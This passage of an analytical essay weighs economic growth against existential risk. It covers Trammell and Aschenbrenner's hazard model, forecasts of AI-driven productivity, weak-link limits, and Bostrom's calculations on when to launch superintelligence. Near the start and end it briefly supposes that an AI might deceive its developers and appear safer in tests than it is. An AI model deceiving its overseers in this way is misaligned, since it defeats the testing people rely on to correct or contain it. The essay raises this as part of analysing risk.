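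The steps may also be more dangerous when they come quickly. In a more general version of the model, the yearly hazard is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power called *ζ* (zeta). Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^*ζ* but halves the time taken, so the total changes by a factor of 2^(*ζ* − 1):

| *ζ* | Total transition risk when progress is twice as fast |
|---|---|
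| 0.5 | 29% lower |
| 1 | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 41% higher |
| 2 | 100% higher |

A good planner would respond to faster progress by taking more precautions. Once the planner is already making sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration raises the total risk only if *ζ* is well above 1, and for the usual values of *γ* it would generally lower the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula exaggerates this benefit because it assumes every precaution covers all current experiments at once. Testing sewage for new viruses can protect against many experiments at once, but each laboratory needs its own safety equipment. In their illustration, the planner also doesn't start making sacrifices for another 25 years, and until then the threshold is *ζ* = 1.

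Most real technologies involve both state risk and transition risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a revision of *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that the growth rate with the lowest cumulative risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, explains why going faster can stop being safer beyond some point. Faster progress reduces state risk but adds transition risk. If transition risk rises more than in proportion to speed, the safest speed is finite, and it is above zero as long as there is any state risk.

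The newsletter concludes from this that slowing technological progress usually makes the collapse of civilisation more likely. But the result only rules out a permanent standstill as the safest choice. The safest speed of progress could still be lower or higher than the present one.

### Thorstad's criticism

Thorstad objected to the early version of the model, in which the danger comes from consumption. That assumption makes sense for climate change, since people who consume more tend to burn more fuel. But the people most worried about extinction mainly fear engineered diseases and AI, where the danger comes from what people know how to do. A society could consume very little and still know how to make a deadly virus, so he saw no reason to expect a result about consumption to hold for technology.

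In a footnote, Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply to Thorstad's *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) that their newer model withstands his criticism. They seem to be right on this point, because in the newer model technology raises the hazard directly, and the hazard still falls if people give up enough consumption to control it.

Thorstad also objects that money can't always buy safety. With today's technology, no amount of labour could stop a large asteroid, and Ord himself opposes developing the means to deflect one, because people could use the same technology to steer one towards the Earth. The newer model doesn't fully resolve this objection, because it assumes that a society can always reduce the hazard by giving up more consumption, and that this works well enough to outpace the dangers of new technology (*β* greater than *α*). If that assumption is false, catastrophe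 is certain unless consumption falls to zero, and the speed of growth makes no difference to the final outcome.

His most serious objection is that the model assumes ideal policy. Safety from extinction benefits the whole world, so each country would prefer that others make the sacrifices. A country with 5 percent of the world's people receives roughly 5 percent of the benefit from its own sacrifices. In the model, a planner who counts only that twentieth of the value of survival would start making sacrifices about a century later than the ideal planner. By then the hazard would have climbed to around 1.3 percent a year, and the chance of a catastrophe during the additional century alone would be over 40 percent.

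Rivalry could make this worse. In a 2019 forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and that this fear can be just as strong when they are rich. Wealth would then do little to make them careful. The history of nuclear weapons supports this, since the world's richest countries built most of them.

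Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can weaken or reverse their result. But even if governments underinvest in safety, faster growth still shortens the dangerous period as long as they spend more on safety as they get richer. Slowing down helps if safety depends on things that take time no matter how rich countries are, such as building trust between rivals, or if governments would use extra time better than extra money.

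### Which kind of risk does AI pose?

AI poses both state and transition risks, but the loss of control that most worries advocates of caution is mainly a transition risk, because the danger is concentrated in the period when people first build and deploy systems able to overpower humanity. In slides for a January 2025 conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) themselves give "building an AI with unknown but immediate impact" as an example of transition risk. Their result about state risk is therefore weakest for advanced AI.

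There is also reason to suspect that *ζ* is above 1 for AI. Companies that release models in quick succession have less time to study one model's failures before training the next, and companies that are racing have a reason to shorten their tests. But this argument is informal, and nobody has estimated *ζ*. Developers might learn more from using capable systems than from studying weaker ones for longer.

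If the transition risk of building advanced AI is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe now and will still be 10 percent in ten years, a pause only adds the state risk of those ten years. To offset that added risk, researchers and governments have to use the time to make the transition safer, for instance by finding better ways to test whether a system is deceiving its developers.

Misuse of AI is closer to a state risk. Once many people have a system that can help them design a deadly virus, the danger continues every year until there are good defences. A pause that began just before anyone built such a system would avoid that danger, but one that began just after would prolong it, particularly if people could still run copies they had already downloaded. So the effect of a pause depends on what AI can already do when the pause begins, as well as on how long it lasts.

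Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI could end the time of perils. A well-controlled system might help detect new diseases or check that countries are keeping to a disarmament treaty. If it could quickly remove most of the other risks, each year of delay would add about a year of today's state risk. At 0.1 percent per year, that addition is still small.

The value of *γ* also affects whether anyone should gamble on AI. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner ask how much extinction risk a planner would accept for faster growth. When their equivalent of *γ* is above 1, the planner tolerates very little, however fast AI makes the economy grow, because people who are already well off gain little from becoming much richer. When it is 1 or below, the planner tolerates far more. So the condition that lets growth lead to safety in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's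 model also makes accepting much extinction risk for growth irrational. Someone who uses their model to argue for speed can't defend the gamble by assuming a low *γ*. They would have to argue that AI itself makes humanity's survival more likely.

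## Would advanced AI end the stagnation?

Advanced AI could probably make up for the growth the United States has lost since 1970, at least for a decade or two. Whether it could do much more depends on physical work, because someone or something still has to build, test and repair things. AI has had no clear effect on national productivity so far, but we can infer little from that about AI that could match the best human experts.

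### Is AI already raising productivity?

The recent pickup in American productivity growth probably started too early for AI to be its original cause. In his August 2026 note for the Economic Innovation Group, Chad Syverson points out that it began when firms were still spending little on AI, though AI may have contributed since.

Syverson compared sectors to test whether AI has contributed to productivity growth. If it has, growth should have improved most in the sectors that use AI most, such as information, finance and professional services, and least in those that use it least, such as mining, construction, and hotels and restaurants. He calculated how much each sector's contribution to national productivity growth changed from 2007–2019 to 2019–2025. He then compared that change with the share of the sector's firms that used AI in 2025, giving more weight to larger firms. The sectors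 that used AI more did improve more, but the link was weak enough that it could be chance.

Retail considerably weakens the correlation between AI use and faster productivity growth, because few retailers use AI, yet retail productivity sped up sharply. Without retail, the correlation more than doubles and is much less likely to be due to chance. Syverson warns that excluding retail means treading on "thin statistical ice", and he is right, since dropping the case that fits worst will strengthen almost any correlation.

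AI could also be helping in ways the statistics miss. Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce 100 units a year, and then 10 of them spend a year redesigning the firm around AI. Measured output falls to 90, although the redesign is valuable. The next year all 100 go back to production and make 110 units with the new methods. The statistics show a 10 percent fall and then a 22 percent jump, when the real improvement was 10 percent. Economists call this the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips before it rises. Syverson and two co-authors found that with earlier technologies, the statistics could understate productivity by more than 10 percent, and the understatement could last well over a decade.

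Weak productivity figures don't rule out real gains from AI, but they aren't evidence of gains either, because productivity would also dip if firms wasted a lot of effort on a useless technology.

Software is a better place to look, since programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves a detailed record. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work alone:

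| Stage of the work | Output compared with similar developers |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 17.3 times |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Finished versions released | 1.3 times |

A 180 percent rise in commits led to only a 30 percent rise in releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the continued need for people to review the code and decide what to release. The extra releases may also have been worth little to users. New apps have multiplied since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in four large app marketplaces has not risen.

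The data leave out most software that companies write for their own use and contain little direct information about quality. Still, a 30 percent rise in finished products would be a very large gain for most industries. The increase in releases also grew with each generation of tools, starting at about 10 percent with the earliest kind, which only completed code.

Company executives mostly expect productivity gains from AI to come later. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fed study*, reports that economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis searched about 490,000 transcripts of calls between companies and investors. About 95 percent of the sentences linking AI to productivity were about the future. Daly (2026), in *The AI Moment?*, suggests a reason for the delay. She compares lenders that use AI to check loan applications with early factories that installed electric motors without reorganising.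 Both changes save money, but the larger gains come later.

### Why do the forecasts disagree?

The best-known low forecast comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who published it in 2024. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would take over or speed up within ten years by the average cost saving on those tasks:

gain in TFP = 4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

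That is less than 0.1 percentage points a year. The first number is small because he expected AI to be able to do about a fifth of tasks, and firms to find it profitable for about a quarter of those. He based the second on experiments with early chatbots. He also left out any effect on science because he thought large advances there were unlikely within ten years.

This was a reasonable estimate for the tools of 2023, but those tools are now out of date. The same method gives a very different answer with other inputs. If firms could use AI profitably in 30 percent of tasks and cut the cost of each by 30 percent, TFP would rise by 9 percent, or about 0.9 points a year over a decade.

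BMO Economics' *Is the U.S. Productivity Revival Sustainable?* (2026) collects newer estimates, and Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, cite a reply to Acemoglu by the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. All of these are for roughly the next ten years:

| Forecast | What grows faster | Extra growth, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP | Under 0.1 |
| Congressional Budget Office | TFP | 0.1 |
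| Most private-sector economists | Output per hour | 0.1–0.3 |
| Aghion and Bunel | TFP | 0.7 |
| Anthropic, early 2026 | Output per hour | 1.0–1.2 |

Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in a high estimate. Its November 2025 estimate, 1.8 percentage points, was higher than its newer one. Syverson estimates that earlier technologies of this importance raised productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 points for a decade or two, which is similar to Anthropic's newer estimate and about as much as American growth fell after 1970.

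These forecasts mostly concern tools like the ones firms already have, so they are weak evidence about advanced AI, which could do most expert work, including research.

### What if AI did the research?

Most growth models predict an enormous acceleration if AI can replace human workers in nearly everything. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous record by at least 30 percent. Investment can currently buy more machines but not more people. If AI systems can do people's work, investment can also expand the workforce, and the extra output can pay for more investment, which could make growth explosive.

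Research strengthens the loop even though ideas are getting harder to find. Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply that doubling research effort eventually raises the level of technology by only about 25 percent. But if doubling the machines and AI workers also doubles output with the old technology, doubling them along with research effort multiplies output by 2 × 1.25 = 2.5. When doubling the inputs more than doubles output, each round of investment is proportionally larger than the last, and growth keeps accelerating. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, growth would still accelerate if doubling the machines and workers raised output with the old technology by only a little more than 60 percent.

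In another version of their argument, technology doesn't improve at all. They estimate that the computing needed to match one human brain costs about $15,000. At that price, an economy that invests about a fifth of its income, as many already do, could grow by more than 30 percent a year just by building AI workers. But nobody knows how much computing a brain does, and the $15,000 covers chips and electricity but not a body for physical work such as laying bricks.

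Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates the whole loop and lets users set their own assumptions. Investment buys computing power and better algorithms, which let AI take over more tasks. Output then rises, and some of it is reinvested in AI. The model includes some constraints on growth, such as the cost of building factories quickly and a fixed supply of land. However, it treats manual and mental tasks alike, so it can't show what happens if AI can do office work long before it can do plumbing. It also leaves out all technological progress unrelated to AI.

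Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the chance of explosive growth by the end of the century is about even. Their reasons for doubt include regulation, scarce land and energy, and the use of economic models far outside tested conditions.

### Weak links

Many economists expect much less, because they think that progress on some tasks soon makes the remaining ones the limit. A simple case shows how this works. Imagine an economy of 100 workers, in which 40 do mental work and 60 do physical work. Every unit of output takes both kinds in fixed proportions, as a house needs both plans and bricklaying. AI then does all the mental work for free. If the 40 displaced workers take up physical work, output can rise to:

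100 ÷ 60 ≈ 1.67 times its old level

So even if tasks that make up 40 percent of costs become free, output can grow by at most about two thirds, or 2.6 percent a year over twenty years. All of that gain depends on people changing jobs. If none of the 40 workers can do physical work, output doesn't rise at all, because the economy already had enough plans for the houses it could build.

The ceiling rises steeply as AI takes over the last few tasks:

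| Share of costs that becomes free | Output afterwards | Growth a year over twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times | 0.1% |
| 40% | 1.67 times | 2.6% |
| 80% | 5 times | 8.4% |
| 95% | 20 times | 16% |
| 99% | 100 times | 26% |

Growth of 30 percent a year for twenty years would multiply output by 190. If tasks must be done in fixed proportions, AI would have to take over about 99.5 percent of the work for that to happen.

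Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, were among the first to apply this reasoning to AI. In one of their examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. Growth stays steady instead of exploding, and workers still earn about two thirds of all income even when they have hardly any tasks left. This is Baumol's cost disease again. Automated goods become so cheap that people spend most of their money on everything else. Computers have followed this pattern. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a desktop computer today has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, but productivity has not risen by anything like that much.

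Jones and Tonetti make the proportions slightly flexible. If tasks with a share *s* of total costs become free, then:

new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(*σ* ÷ (1 − *σ*))

Here *σ* (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. It is 0 when tasks must be combined in fixed proportions. At 1 or above, making a single task free would raise output without limit. They use 0.3, close to the 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated for software. At 0.3, making software free would raise output by less than 1 percent, since software is about 2 percent of the American economy. Making every kind of mental work free, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise output by 19 percent.

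That 19 percent seems too low for a world with AI that capable, because the formula holds the output of all other tasks fixed, which in effect assumes that the displaced workers do nothing. If they all moved into the remaining tasks and were worth as much there, the same assumptions would give a gain of 78 percent. The true gain is probably somewhere in between, since many accountants could become carers or electricians, but not all of them would be good at it.

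Spread over twenty years, gains of 19 and 78 percent amount to 0.9 and 2.9 percent a year, compared with a slowdown of 1.2 percentage points after 1970. Weak links are therefore a strong argument against explosive growth, but a much weaker one against the claim that AI could end the stagnation for a generation. They do suggest that the boost would end once AI had taken over all the tasks it could do.

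AI might also be needed just to keep growth where it is. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been 87 percent lower. They identified the automated tasks by asking ChatGPT, a method they call "heroic", so the exact figure is doubtful. But if past growth depended on steadily automating new tasks, some of AI's contribution may only replace gains that older technologies no longer provide.

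They also simulated future growth. If machines keep improving at their past pace, growth rises only from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than with steady growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. No real economy can have infinite income, so this means only that the model breaks down. In newer results that Jones presented in a May 2026 talk, the slow case barely changed, but growth in the fast case reached 13 percent by 2040.

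The slow simulation sets AI's future pace equal to that of tractors and typewriters, so it assumes much of what it seems to show. Bayesian Investor argues in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that even the fast simulation brings automation too late, and expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. But even the earlier version of the fast simulation begins with growth of 4.2 percent, nearly twice the rate at which American output per hour has grown since 2019. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and co-authors in which growth can explode despite weak links if automation spreads quickly enough. So much of the disagreement is about how fast AI will take over the last tasks.

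*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests that one of those last tasks will be checking the work. Even if AI did 99 percent of a job, growth would still depend on the people who check its work. This limit is real but distant, because an economy held back only by its last 1 percent could be 100 times larger than today's (see table).

Weak links may delay the benefits of AI without delaying its dangers. Jones points out that a chain works only if every link holds, so breaking one link is enough to break the chain. Someone could therefore use an AI that is superb at programming and nothing else to attack the financial system, while growth from that AI would have to wait for progress on all the other tasks.

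### What if AI also ran robots?

Physical work sets the ceiling in the 40 percent case. If AI could do that work too, investment could supply every input except land and raw materials, and growth would depend on how fast machines could make more machines.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, tried to calculate how quickly the economy could copy itself if it needed no workers and put all its output into growing. He used US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He found that physical output would double about once a year using only the production methods of 2017, or every 20 months if half of the output went to consumers.

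The main difference from today's economy is that more investment would be worthwhile. Americans now consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, because a new factory is useless without people to work in it. Robots would do that work cheaply. A $30,000 robot that did the work of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of working day and night.

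Binder's results are about physical quantities, not GDP, and he expects growth to start much more slowly than the yearly doubling because few robots exist today and the machine tools needed to build more are scarce. The first doubling of electricity supply would take about four years. He also sets aside the possibility that some jobs will always need people. If people still had to do one task in 20 (the 95 percent row of the table), production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short, because everyone displaced from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives only a 3.6-fold rise for the same case, again because it leaves out the displaced workers. Either rise would be larger than that from a century of growth at 1.2 percent.

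The calculation is useful because it shows that neither the cost of robots nor a shortage of new ideas rules out very fast growth. The weakest step is Binder's earlier claim that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot. He reasons that the hardware has long been good enough and only the control was missing. But his examples of what current systems can do are folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes, which are much simpler than rewiring an old house. Mental work could be automated years before most physical work.

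Production might rise a good deal even in those years. *The industrial explosion*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, suggests that AI could direct human workers, for instance by telling an unskilled person how to repair a machine. It estimates that better instructions could double each worker's output, better management could triple it, and people leaving office jobs could double the number of manual workers. Together, these changes could raise production about tenfold. The essay describes these guesses as uncertain, and I expect the tripling from management to be the hardest to achieve.

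### Driving, drugs and electricity

Driverless taxis show how slowly AI can spread in the physical world. In 2005, several driverless cars completed a desert race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. More than twenty years later, Waymo, the taxi company owned by Google's parent, gives over half a million rides a week. Fortune reported in November 2026 that, by Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That month, California barred the cars from freeways after several drove into a closed construction area. Developers spent most of those twenty years on rare situations like that one. More general AI might learn to handle them faster, but driving mistakes will always do more harm than errors in a written draft.

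AI seems likely to do more good in medicine than in any other physical field, but medicine has a similar difficulty. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins, which had usually required specialised software. About 11 percent of the designs attached to their targets in laboratory tests. A protein that attaches to its target may still be poisonous or do nothing for the patient. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that experiments to check AI's suggestions remain slow and expensive.

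Scientists describe the same problem. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. More said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown than said it had shrunk. Reporting on the survey, Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, observes that AI is less help in the laboratory. Consistent with this, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that reading and writing made up over half of scientists' research-related messages to ChatGPT.

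A longer backlog of ideas can be useful. A laboratory that can test ten a year does better choosing from a hundred than from twenty, provided that it can tell which are promising. Choosing well matters most for drugs, because about nine in ten of those that enter human trials fail. AI cannot make a trial much shorter if doctors need five years to see whether patients survive. But if better predictions raised the success rate from one in ten to two in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs. That would be a big improvement, though far short of what some AI companies promise. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei's prediction that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of biology and medicine into 5 to 10.

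Better medicine would barely raise measured productivity. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) agrees with Jones that AI will add little to GDP for some time, but suggests that its health benefits could matter more than its effect on growth. If AI gave people several more years of healthy life, most would probably consider the stagnation over, whatever happened to output per hour.

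Electricity could become a limit sooner than laboratories. American electricity consumption grew 2.4 percent in 2025, a rate at which it would take 29 years to double. Binder's forecast of four years assumes that investment is abundant and that only the building work itself takes time. Suppose a power line takes eight years, five of them for permits. Even if robots built it overnight, the permits would still take five years. AI could prepare the applications faster, but officials, courts and neighbours would still need time to respond unless governments changed the rules. Thiel made the same point about drugs and reactors. Competition might push governments to change the rules, and Binder expects factories to move to whichever states or countries allow the robots.

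### Mathematics, where nothing physical needs testing

Mathematics shows what AI can do without these obstacles. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how closely computers can approximate the best answer to hard puzzles. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 analysis on LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had settled 32 of the top 100 in six months, more than were settled from 1992 to 2025.

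These results are strong evidence against the idea that AI can only repeat what people already know. They also fit the weak-link account unusually well. Mathematical research consists of finding arguments and checking them, and software such as the proof checker Lean can do the checking on an ordinary computer. With both steps automated, progress accelerated within months. But people still have to understand the results, and even in mathematics that has become a bottleneck. The 2027 edition of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as usual, and its organisers now require an author of each one to explain the work in a video.

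Few industries can test their work as easily as mathematicians can. Chip design and software come closest, because engineers can test much of their work by simulation. Drug research and construction are among the furthest from it. If AI advances fastest where testing is easiest, the gap between computing and the physical economy that Thiel complained about in 2011 could widen before it narrows.

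## What would a delay to advanced AI cost, and what would it buy?

If advanced AI would speed up growth and cure diseases, delaying it by a year would lower later incomes by roughly 1 to 8 percent and could lead to up to 62 million deaths that AI would have prevented. The delay would also give researchers another year to make the technology safer. Among people alive today, it would save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about three quarters of a percentage point. Nobody knows how much a year would reduce that risk, and people also disagree about whether to count future generations.

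### Lost income

If AI raises the growth rate, a delay holds later income below the path it would otherwise have followed:

shortfall = 1 − e^(−added growth × length of delay)

For short delays, this is close to multiplying the two numbers:

| Added growth, points a year | 1-year delay | 5-year delay | 10-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 3 | 3% | 14% | 26% |
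| 8 | 8% | 33% | 55% |

The first row matches the Congressional Budget Office's forecast for AI, and the second is close to Anthropic's. The last row is roughly the level that Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation reaches by 2040.

The large percentages in the last row apply to people who would be rich by today's standards. Suppose income grows by 2 percent a year without advanced AI and by 10 percent with it. After 20 years, income would be 7.4 times today's if advanced AI arrived at once, 6.8 times with a one-year delay, 5.0 times with a five-year delay and 1.5 times under a halt.

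The loss is much smaller if the boost is temporary. If AI adds one percentage point to annual growth for 20 years and then stops, a one-year delay leaves income 1 percent lower for about 20 years, after which it catches up. The total loss is about a fifth of one year's income.

### Lives lost by waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, according to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026), a paper on when to develop AI far more capable than any human. That is 62 million people a year, so 62 million is the most lives that could be lost to a one-year delay. The true number would be lower, because even excellent medicine would not prevent every death.

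Cures would also take years to test and distribute, but that wouldn't reduce the number of deaths a delay causes. Suppose AI eventually halves annual deaths from 62 million to 31 million. If the fall takes 20 years, deaths drop by 1.55 million each year, so a one-year delay causes 1.55 million extra deaths a year for 20 years, or 31 million in total. If the fall takes 40 years, the delay causes half as many extra deaths a year for twice as long, again 31 million in total. Governments could prevent some of these extra deaths by using the delay to prepare hospitals and simplify drug trials, so that cures spread faster once they exist.

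About 0.75 percent of the world's people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent all of these deaths, a one-year delay must lower the chance that AI kills everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points to save more existing people than it loses. If AI would only halve the number of deaths, the threshold is about 0.4 points.

### What if future generations count?

Someone who takes an impersonal view, which also counts people who might live in the future, should accept much longer delays. In *Astronomical waste*, Bostrom (2003) argued that a very advanced civilisation could spread through the reachable universe and support an enormous number of happy people. Each year of delay means fewer of those people will ever live. But he concluded that utilitarians should maximise the safety of technological development rather than its speed.

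The reason is that a good future could last a very long time. If it would last a billion years, one extra percentage point in the chance of reaching it is worth 10 million years of it, which is far longer than any delay anyone is proposing.

But waiting also adds background risk, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume to be 0.1 percent a year. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighed this accumulating danger against the one-off danger of launching AI. The chance of survival is highest if people launch when another year would add as much background risk as it removes from the launch:

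AI risk at which to launch = *h* ÷ (*h* + *r*)

Here *h* is the background hazard and *r* is the rate at which safety research shrinks the AI risk. Suppose that AI launched today would have a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, and that research cuts this chance by a tenth each year, which makes *r* about 0.105. With *h* at 0.001, the best time to launch is in 38 years, when the AI risk has fallen to 0.9 percent.

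This result assumes that research keeps cutting the risk at the same pace for decades, which is optimistic. If progress stopped after ten years, there would be no reason to wait any longer.

### The case for people alive today

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom took a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. All of them will die fairly soon unless medicine improves enormously. He therefore compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition and rejected the popular comparison with Russian roulette.

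His first calculation considers only two options, launching AI now or never. The average person has about 40 years left, because life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom assumed that superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. Such people die at a rate of about 0.07 percent a year, and at that rate life would last 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years, on average. If *x* is the chance that AI kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when:

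(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

*x* < 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 97%

The 97 percent comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If AI adds only 20 years, the limit is 1 − 40 ÷ 60, or 33 percent. The table applies the same formula to other gains:

| Years of life that AI adds | Highest risk at which launching raises life expectancy |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5% |
| 5 | 11% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 100 | 71% |
| 1,360 | 97% |

The limit also falls if people care less about the distant future. If each year counts for 3 percent less than the one before, the limit for the 1,400-year case drops from 97 to 44 percent, because most of the extra centuries then count for very little. A better quality of life raises the limit. If AI adds 20 years of life, the limit is 33 percent, but it rises to 67 percent if AI also makes life twice as good.

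### When should the waiting stop?

A choice between now and never leaves out the option that most advocates of caution want, which is to launch later, when AI is safer. Bostrom added it by letting the risk fall over time. Waiting another year then has two main effects. Safety research removes part of the remaining risk, which raises the chance of gaining 1,400 years. But some people die during the year and lose that chance for good. Life expectancy is highest if the launch comes when these effects cancel out:

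AI risk at which to launch = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before advanced AI (1 ÷ 40, or 0.025), *m*₁ is the yearly rate afterwards (1 ÷ 1,400, or 0.0007), and *r* is again the rate at which the AI risk falls.

Take the same case as before, with a 50 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year:

AI risk at which to launch = (0.025 − 0.0007) ÷ (0.025 + 0.105) ≈ 18.6%

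wait = ln(50 ÷ 18.6) ÷ 0.105 ≈ 9.4 years

The wait raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910. How long it is best to wait depends on whose interests count. On the person-affecting view, it is best to launch after 9.4 years, with nearly a one in five chance of killing everyone, while on the impersonal view it is best to wait 38 years, until the risk is below 1 percent.

Here are Bostrom's results for a range of cases:

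| Yearly fall in AI risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays mostly make sense when safety research progresses fairly slowly. Very fast research soon completes the safety work, whereas if progress is very slow, waiting improves safety little and more people die in the meantime.

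These waits are probably too short, even for someone who accepts Bostrom's values. In his model, 2.5 percent of people die every year from the start, more than three times the real figure of 0.75 percent. This constant rate gives the right average lifespan but puts far too many deaths in the first decade. At the real rate, the launch risk in the example falls from 18.6 to about 6 percent, and the wait lengthens from 9.4 to 20 years. The best answer is somewhere between these two results, because the people alive today will die at a rising rate as they age.

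The best launch date also differs from person to person. By the same formula, someone with ten years left to live should want to wait only about four months in this example, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years. Bostrom notes that people who are poor or unhappy also have less to lose from an early launch. If society gives extra weight to the worst off, as many philosophers think it should, he expects the best date to be earlier.

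### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

In a more detailed version, Bostrom distinguished the time before anyone can build advanced AI from a pause between building it and deploying it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system is built, because researchers can then study it directly and use it to help with the work. He expects progress to slow later as the easy discoveries run out.

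One of his scenarios starts with a 50 percent risk and advanced AI five years away. The risk then falls as follows:

| Stage | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before advanced AI exists | 5 years | 5% | 39% |
| Just after it exists | 3.6 months | 70% | 27% |
| Next stage | 1 year | 25% | 20% |
| Later | 5 years | 5% | 16% |

Less than four months of work on the finished system cuts the risk by more than the previous five years did. The best pause in this scenario lasts 1.3 years, until the end of the third row. If developers could also build the system sooner, the best plan would be to skip the first five years, pause for the same 1.3 years, and launch at a risk of 26 percent. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Hurrying is no longer best when the danger is great enough. With a starting risk of 80 percent, the best plan is to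 take the full five years and then pause for 2.2 years.

The argument for a late pause is plausible, since engineers usually learn more from testing a machine than from thinking about its design. But the rates are Bostrom's assumptions. Researchers would have to contain the system while they studied it, and a system capable of deceiving them could appear safer in tests than it was. Developers would also have to pause when the commercial temptation to continue was greatest. Bostrom acknowledges that the leading company is only months ahead of its rivals, so it could not pause alone for long before they caught up. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, for instance by becoming permanent.

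This model gives the stagnation argument some support, because slow progress in medicine means that more people die while waiting for advanced AI. If medicine could make people live much longer without it, a longer pause would be best. When Bostrom assumed that the death rate drops to its post-AI level as soon as the system exists, the best pause in the scenario above lengthened from 1.3 to 6.3 years.

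### Is it fair to count only people alive today?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objected that Bostrom's approach ignores both future generations and what people want. Many people care about what happens after their death, and Häggström doubts that most would accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. His doubt is reasonable, though no survey settles the matter. People who refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once are more cautious than Bostrom's basic model assumes. Bostrom also tested a version that assumes more caution, but the waits changed only moderately.

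Häggström's other main objection concerns consent. A surgeon needs the patient's permission and risks only that patient's life, whereas a company that launches a dangerous AI risks everyone's life, including the lives of people who would have refused. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree first. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. When a reader of the LessWrong edition of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* raised a similar point, Bostrom replied that one can study the consequences of a choice without deciding who should make it, which is true but doesn't answer the objection.

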